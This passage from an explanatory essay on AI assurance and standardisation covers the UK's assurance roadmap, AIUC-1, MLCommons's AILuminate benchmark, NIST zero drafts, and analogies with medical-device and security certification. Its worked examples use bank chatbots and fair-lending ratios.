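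The Commission accepts that the public has a right to see standards that form part of EU law, which by its own reasoning has included EN 18286 since October. It doesn't extend this right to drafts or minutes, arguing that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. That is awkward, because outsiders' objections to a measure would be most useful before the standard is final. Anyone may comment during the public enquiry, but commenters see the text the experts agreed on without the arguments behind it.

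### Why the UK started with the assessors

The UK government named four barriers to third-party AI assurance in its September 2025 roadmap:

- **Quality:** customers can't easily tell good assurance from bad.
- **Skills:** few people combine knowledge of AI, law, governance and standards.
- **Information access:** companies hesitate to show assessors their data and models.
- **Innovation:** assurance firms have few places to develop new methods with AI developers, and weak incentives to invest.

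The roadmap considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance. Professional certification or registration would cover individual assessors. Process certification would give a quality mark to a method, such as a firm's procedure for a bias audit. Accreditation would cover the assurance firm. Certifying the AI products themselves was outside the roadmap's scope.

The government chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for accrediting firms or certifying methods. Few suitable standards existed for accreditors to use, and assurance firms often combine methods differently for each client. A certified method might also be hard to change as practice improved. The roadmap suggests auditing as the first specialism, since it is more mature than the rest of the field.

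Training auditors is a reasonable place to start, because a well-trained auditor can notice an inverted ratio even if no standard mentions it. But training doesn't give auditors access to a model, and two excellent auditors can still disagree about whether 0.80 is the right limit. The government knows this, so it also plans guidelines on what information companies should share.

The consortium set up to build the profession launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need. Certification comes later. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs the consortium. It had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, a scheme from which a professional body stands to gain members and fees.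 techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the industry advisory group, so companies that need audits will help shape the rules for auditors.

The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications for the first round due to open in spring 2026. techUK's account of the consortium's launch in June mentions no grants. The fund equals about 1% of the British assurance market's annual value, so even if it works well, it can support little more than experiments.

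### AIUC-1, AILuminate and NIST

Private groups can move faster than official standards bodies, but each has its own reasons for writing a standard.

**AIUC-1** is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched in 2025 and also arranges insurance for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it combines checks on a company's policies with technical tests of the agent, which the company must repeat while its certificate is valid.

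The start-up benefits if customers come to expect AIUC-1 certificates, so it has a reason to make the standard popular and perhaps easy to pass. Insurance creates a reason to keep the testing strict. Suppose an insurer charges €50,000 to cover an agent that has a 2% chance of causing a €1 million loss. The expected payout is €20,000. If lax testing lets through an agent with an 8% chance, the expected payout rises to €80,000, and the insurer can expect to lose €30,000.

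This incentive works only for harm that leads to a claim on the policy. An applicant whom the bank's loan agent wrongly refuses may never find out why, and so may never claim. A certificate designed around insurable losses therefore may not cover discrimination well.

**AILuminate** is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Version 1.0, from December 2024, tests how a model responds to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy and specialised advice. MLCommons published 12,000 practice prompts and kept another 12,000 private for the official test, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test prompts.

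The results are grades from "Poor" to "Excellent", and most depend on how a model compares with a reference system made from open models. If the reference system gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, a model that does so for 1% to 3% is graded "Good". These grades are useful for comparing suppliers, but a bank that wants to know how many customers might get a harmful answer needs the rate itself.

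MLCommons's top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers. A test of 12,000 prompts is large enough to measure this overall. But if the prompts are spread evenly, each category has only 1,000, and even no unsafe answers in a category would only show that its rate is below about 0.3%. Several MLCommons members build or sell AI models, so they have an interest in what counts as unsafe and where the grade thresholds are set. They also benefit from a common test because it saves them from taking dozens of different ones.

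In 2025, NIST began writing "zero drafts", early texts that it gives to standards bodies as a starting point for their committees. Its first topics included the documentation of datasets and models, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. NIST doesn't sell certificates or insurance, but it is part of the Commerce Department, and its mission includes the competitiveness of American industry. If its drafts become the basis of international standards, American companies' existing practices may already meet them.

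A zero draft on documentation could help the bank more than another benchmark would. If every supplier described its training data and test results under the same headings, the bank could compare three chatbots in an afternoon. It would still have to test its chosen chatbot on questions from its own customers.

### The argument for more standardisation

Much of the appeal of standardising evidence is the time it saves. Suppose an LLM supplier has 40 banks as customers, and each sends its own questionnaire that takes 30 hours to answer, for a total of 1,200 hours. If the banks accepted a common file that took 100 hours to prepare and five more to adapt for each customer, the total would fall to 300. Standardised evidence would also let a bank that changed platforms take its old test results along and still read them.

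A standard method also gives companies less room to choose a favourable test. A bank can limit its own choice by committing to a test beforehand, but that doesn't make its results comparable with another bank's.

The objections mostly concern methods and pass marks:

- **Risk depends on context.** A 3% error rate may be fine for a chatbot that gives branch opening hours and unacceptable for one that quotes early-repayment fees.
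- **Methods age quickly.** When the Commission requested its standards in May 2023, few companies used AI agents. Many do now, and the standards still aren't finished.
- **Companies aim for the target.** Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 450 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.75. The bank needs to approve 30 more women to reach 0.80. It could look for creditworthy women whom the model wrongly refused, or it could approve 30 of the refused women at random. Both methods produce a pass, but the second leaves some women with loans they can't repay.
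- **A standard can imply agreement that doesn't exist.** The UK roadmap gives this as a risk of certifying assurance methods too early. The spread of the four-fifths rule beyond American hiring is an example.

None of these is a good reason for two banks to define "approval rate" differently, or for their logs to use incompatible formats. An imperfect common definition can still be useful, as long as everyone knows what it is.

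### Compare medical devices and security certification

Medical devices are a favourite example for supporters of standards, and steam sterilisation shows why. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes a decision that adds EN ISO 17665:2024, on sterilisation by moist heat, to the harmonised standards for diagnostic devices. Suppose steam at a certain temperature kills 90% of microbes each minute, and an instrument starts with a million of them. After 12 minutes, the expected number of survivors is

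1,000,000 × 0.1¹² = 0.000001

or one survivor for every million instruments. Steam behaves the same way in Lisbon and Helsinki, so a committee can specify a method and a pass mark and expect them to work in both places.

Credit models have no equivalent of that 90%, because the approval ratio can fall from 0.90 to 0.78 if different people apply next year, even when the model hasn't changed. Some parts of AI testing are closer to sterilisation, such as checking that a system rejects a corrupted file or logs every decision. These are good candidates for detailed standards because the right result hardly depends on who the customers are.

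Medical standards also need constant updating. NSF's *EU Updates Harmonised Standards Under the MDR* (2026) describes a decision that revised references to existing standards and added new ones, covering subjects from surgical implants to washer-disinfectors. AI standards will need updating at least as much, and CEN and CENELEC have yet to finish the first set.

Assessors may also apply the same rules differently. According to NSF's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), notified bodies for medical devices interpreted some of their duties so differently that the Commission had to set uniform procedures. They differed on matters such as quotations, timelines and recertification, which are much simpler than deciding whether human oversight is adequate. This supports the British decision to work on the assessors early.

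Security certification can be too slow for products that change often. The UK roadmap cites a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. If the supplier of the bank's chatbot updates its LLM every three months and certification takes nine, the supplier will have updated the LLM three times by the time the certificate arrives.

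The supplier could certify its process for testing updates instead. That certificate would stay current longer but contain less information about the version customers are using. The bank could accept it as evidence of the supplier's general practice and run its own short test after each update.

### Set a trigger where a pass mark would be premature

Pass marks should be standardised last, except where nearly everyone agrees on what they should be. No bank wants a chatbot that reveals one customer's balance to another, so a standard could treat any such case in testing as a failure. Pass marks for fair lending should come later, because people disagree about which measure matters and how large a gap between groups a lender can justify.

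New York City's hiring law avoids the disagreement by fixing the formula and setting no minimum. A supervisor could go further, without setting a universal limit, by requiring every bank to calculate the approval ratio and the approval rates for creditworthy women and men in the same way, and to explain any result below a set level. A bank with a good explanation could keep its model. Banks would still have some incentive to aim for that level, so the supervisor should also examine a few that were just above it. If five of the 50 banks fell below the level and the supervisor picked another five from just above it, it would have ten files to examine closely.
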